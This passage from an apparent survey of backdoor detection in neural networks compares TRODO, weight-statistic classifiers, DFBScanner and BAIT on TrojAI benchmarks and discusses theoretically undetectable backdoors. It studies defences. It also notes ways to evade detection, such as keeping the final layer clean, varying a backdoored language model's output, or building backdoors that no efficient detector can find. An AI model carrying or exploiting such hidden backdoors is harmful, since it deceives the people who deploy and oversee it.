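A backdoored model should have more "blind spots", regions where it confidently classifies meaningless images, so S should be higher. TRODO is fast and can handle all-to-all attacks because it does not test the classes one by one. It sets the size of the change and the alarm threshold using a clean model trained on another dataset.

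With a few clean training images to distort, TRODO classified 90.7% of models correctly when all triggers led to one target and 87.5% in the all-to-all case. Without such images, its accuracy was about 79% in both cases. Two adaptive attacks lowered its accuracy to between 76% and 87%, depending on the attack and the type of backdoor.

TRODO's performance still depends on how the backdoor was made. For simple models, Mirzaei and colleagues prove that the expected signal grows at least in proportion to the share of poisoned data times the size of the trigger, so the guaranteed minimum is small when little of the data is poisoned and the trigger is faint. TRODO's accuracy on TrojAI's image classifiers ranged from 86% in the earliest models to 61% in round 11, where MM-BD scored 51%.

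### Different test sets, different winners

Mirzaei et al. and Yu, Yin et al. each tested Neural Cleanse, MM-BD and FreeEagle on CIFAR-10 models, using similar lists of attacks. Each score in the table is the average of the share of backdoored models detected and the share of clean models passed, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Mirzaei and colleagues | Yu, Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
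| FreeEagle | 82% | 54% |
| MM-BD | 77% | 53% |
| Neural Cleanse | 53% | 67% |

The method that ranks worst in one study ranks best in the other. This is probably due partly to architecture, because the first column covers only ResNet-18 and the second covers seven designs, and partly to thresholds. Zhang, Bai and colleagues found that the older detectors' published thresholds worked so badly on their models that they had to choose new thresholds, using known clean and backdoored examples. A user with one suspect model can't do this, so all these figures probably overstate how well the detectors would work for her. The figures also make it hard to take any detector's lead in its own paper at face value.

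### Training a classifier on weights

Weight analysis explicitly requires example models. The defender collects many models that she knows to be clean or backdoored, reduces each one's weights to a list of numbers, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart. Checking another model is then very fast, because she doesn't have to run it.

TrojAI teams summarised each layer's weights with simple statistics, such as the mean, extremes and spread, and with the singular values of the weight matrix. Reese and colleagues attribute these choices partly to the difficulty of comparing networks weight by weight. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so two networks can do the same thing with their weights in different positions. A classifier that compared the weights position by position would mistake this for a real difference.

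Sorting the weights by size removes the problem but discards their positions. For models trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic signs. However, it made results worse for models adapted from the same pretrained network. In TrojAI's round 11, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for ResNet models, presumably because their neurons were still in matching positions and sorting discarded that information.

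Some weight tests need no trained classifier. One TrojAI team added up the final-layer weights for each class, since the features of almost any image must lead to the target class once the trigger is present. If the features are never negative, this should give the target class an unusually large sum. The team then applied a standard outlier test to the sums, which is the DQ method in the comparison above. Its performance depends heavily on the architecture. It detected every patch backdoor in GoogLeNet but none in PreActResNet-18.

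Yu, Fang and colleagues found that backdoors alter the final layer in different ways. In a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, the target class had an unusually high bias instead of large weights. In PreActResNet-18, the average weight was normal, but the distribution had a longer tail. Their detector, DFBScanner, therefore combines several statistics of the final layer and compares them with those of clean models. It detected 97.2% of the backdoors in over 5,000 models and wrongly flagged 1.0% of clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model. An attacker who keeps the final layer clean would presumably defeat it, as with HTell.

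### Weight analysis against trigger inversion in TrojAI

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion the stronger approach overall, especially for the larger models in TrojAI's later rounds, but the scores in individual rounds are more mixed. The table gives the best ROC-AUC they report for each approach.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 10: object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
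| 11: image classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 13: object detection, more varied | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14: game-playing agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16: game-playing agents, more varied | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 17: malware detection | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 18: malware detection | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Small differences between these figures mean little because several teams produced them. Weight analysis evidently did as well as trigger inversion in many rounds and much worse only in round 13. A simpler method, which looked for a linear boundary between clean and backdoored weights, scored even lower in that round, at 0.51 to 0.56, after reaching 0.96 in round 10.

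Round 13 had only 121 training models across three architectures and two kinds of images, or about 20 per combination. That is very few for a classifier that has to learn what normal weights look like for each combination. ODSCAN, which won the round, examines each model separately and used the training models mainly to set its thresholds.

The other main limit was model size. Detection became less accurate as models grew, even with the same dataset and trigger type. According to Reese and colleagues, a large network has many spare weights and can spread a backdoor over small changes that look like ordinary variation, particularly if its normal task is easy. They warn against reading too much into the trend, because larger models also produce more statistics and so require more example models. Compressing a model can change its weights in ways that resemble a backdoor, which may add false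 alarms.

Weight analysis also gives the defender only a probability, while trigger inversion returns a pattern she can test on real inputs and use for unlearning. One TrojAI team suggests using a quick check of the weights to select suspicious models, then a slower search for a trigger to confirm the result.

Neither approach transferred easily to new kinds of models. Rounds 2, 3 and 4 all used image classifiers, and NIST tested the detectors submitted to each round on the models from the other two. One team's round 3 detector did well on its own round but poorly on both others. Another team's round 4 detectors did well on rounds 2 and 4 and reasonably on round 3, so broader detectors were possible, but none of that team's round 3 detectors had worked on round 4 models. Adapting detectors from images to text or malware took a lot of further work.

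### Searching for the answer instead of the trigger

BAIT, which had the best results on chatbots in TrojAI, looks for the text that a backdoor makes the model write rather than for the trigger. A language model writes one token at a time, so if an attacker has trained it to produce a fixed sentence, each token of that sentence strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first of such a sentence, placing it after several ordinary prompts and letting the model continue. It reports a backdoor if some continuation keeps an abnormally high probability.

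This needs only one starting point per token, far fewer than there are possible trigger phrases. On 125 language models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that searched for the trigger and the answer together. It scored 1.00 in round 19 of TrojAI.

This approach assumes a fixed answer rather than a particular kind of trigger. Every backdoor in these tests produced a fixed text, usually of 5 to 20 words. If the wording varies, there is no such text to recover. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

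### Robot controllers

Detectors that inspect a model's internals can still depend on assumptions about the trigger. TrustVLA (July 2026), a defence for robot controllers, examines the controller's internals but relies on the trigger being visible in one part of the camera image. If the trigger is instead the robot's physical state, such as the position of its arm, the image contains no trigger for TrustVLA to find.

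### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) concludes that if a particular computational problem is as hard as researchers believe, no efficient algorithm (one whose running time stays manageable as the model grows) can detect certain backdoors. Even with full access to the weights, such an algorithm could do hardly better than guessing at telling a model with one of these backdoors from a clean one.

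If the assumption holds, no practical scanner can certify every model as clean, whatever statistic it uses. Combining BARBIE, HTell and trigger inversion would not help against these backdoors either, because the combination is still an efficient algorithm.

The result has much less bearing on the backdoors that defenders are likely to meet. It shows that undetectable backdoors exist, but an attacker has to build one deliberately. Someone who poisons a dataset with a sticker trigger gets whatever weights the training produces, and those often contain a trace. Hardness results of this kind also apply as problems become very large, so they do not set a detection limit for a particular ResNet-18. The result also rests on an unproven assumption, as is usual in cryptography.

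An undetectable backdoor may still be removable, for example by further training or by altering the inputs. Whether this works depends on how the attacker built the backdoor, and the user would have no reliable way to check whether it had worked.
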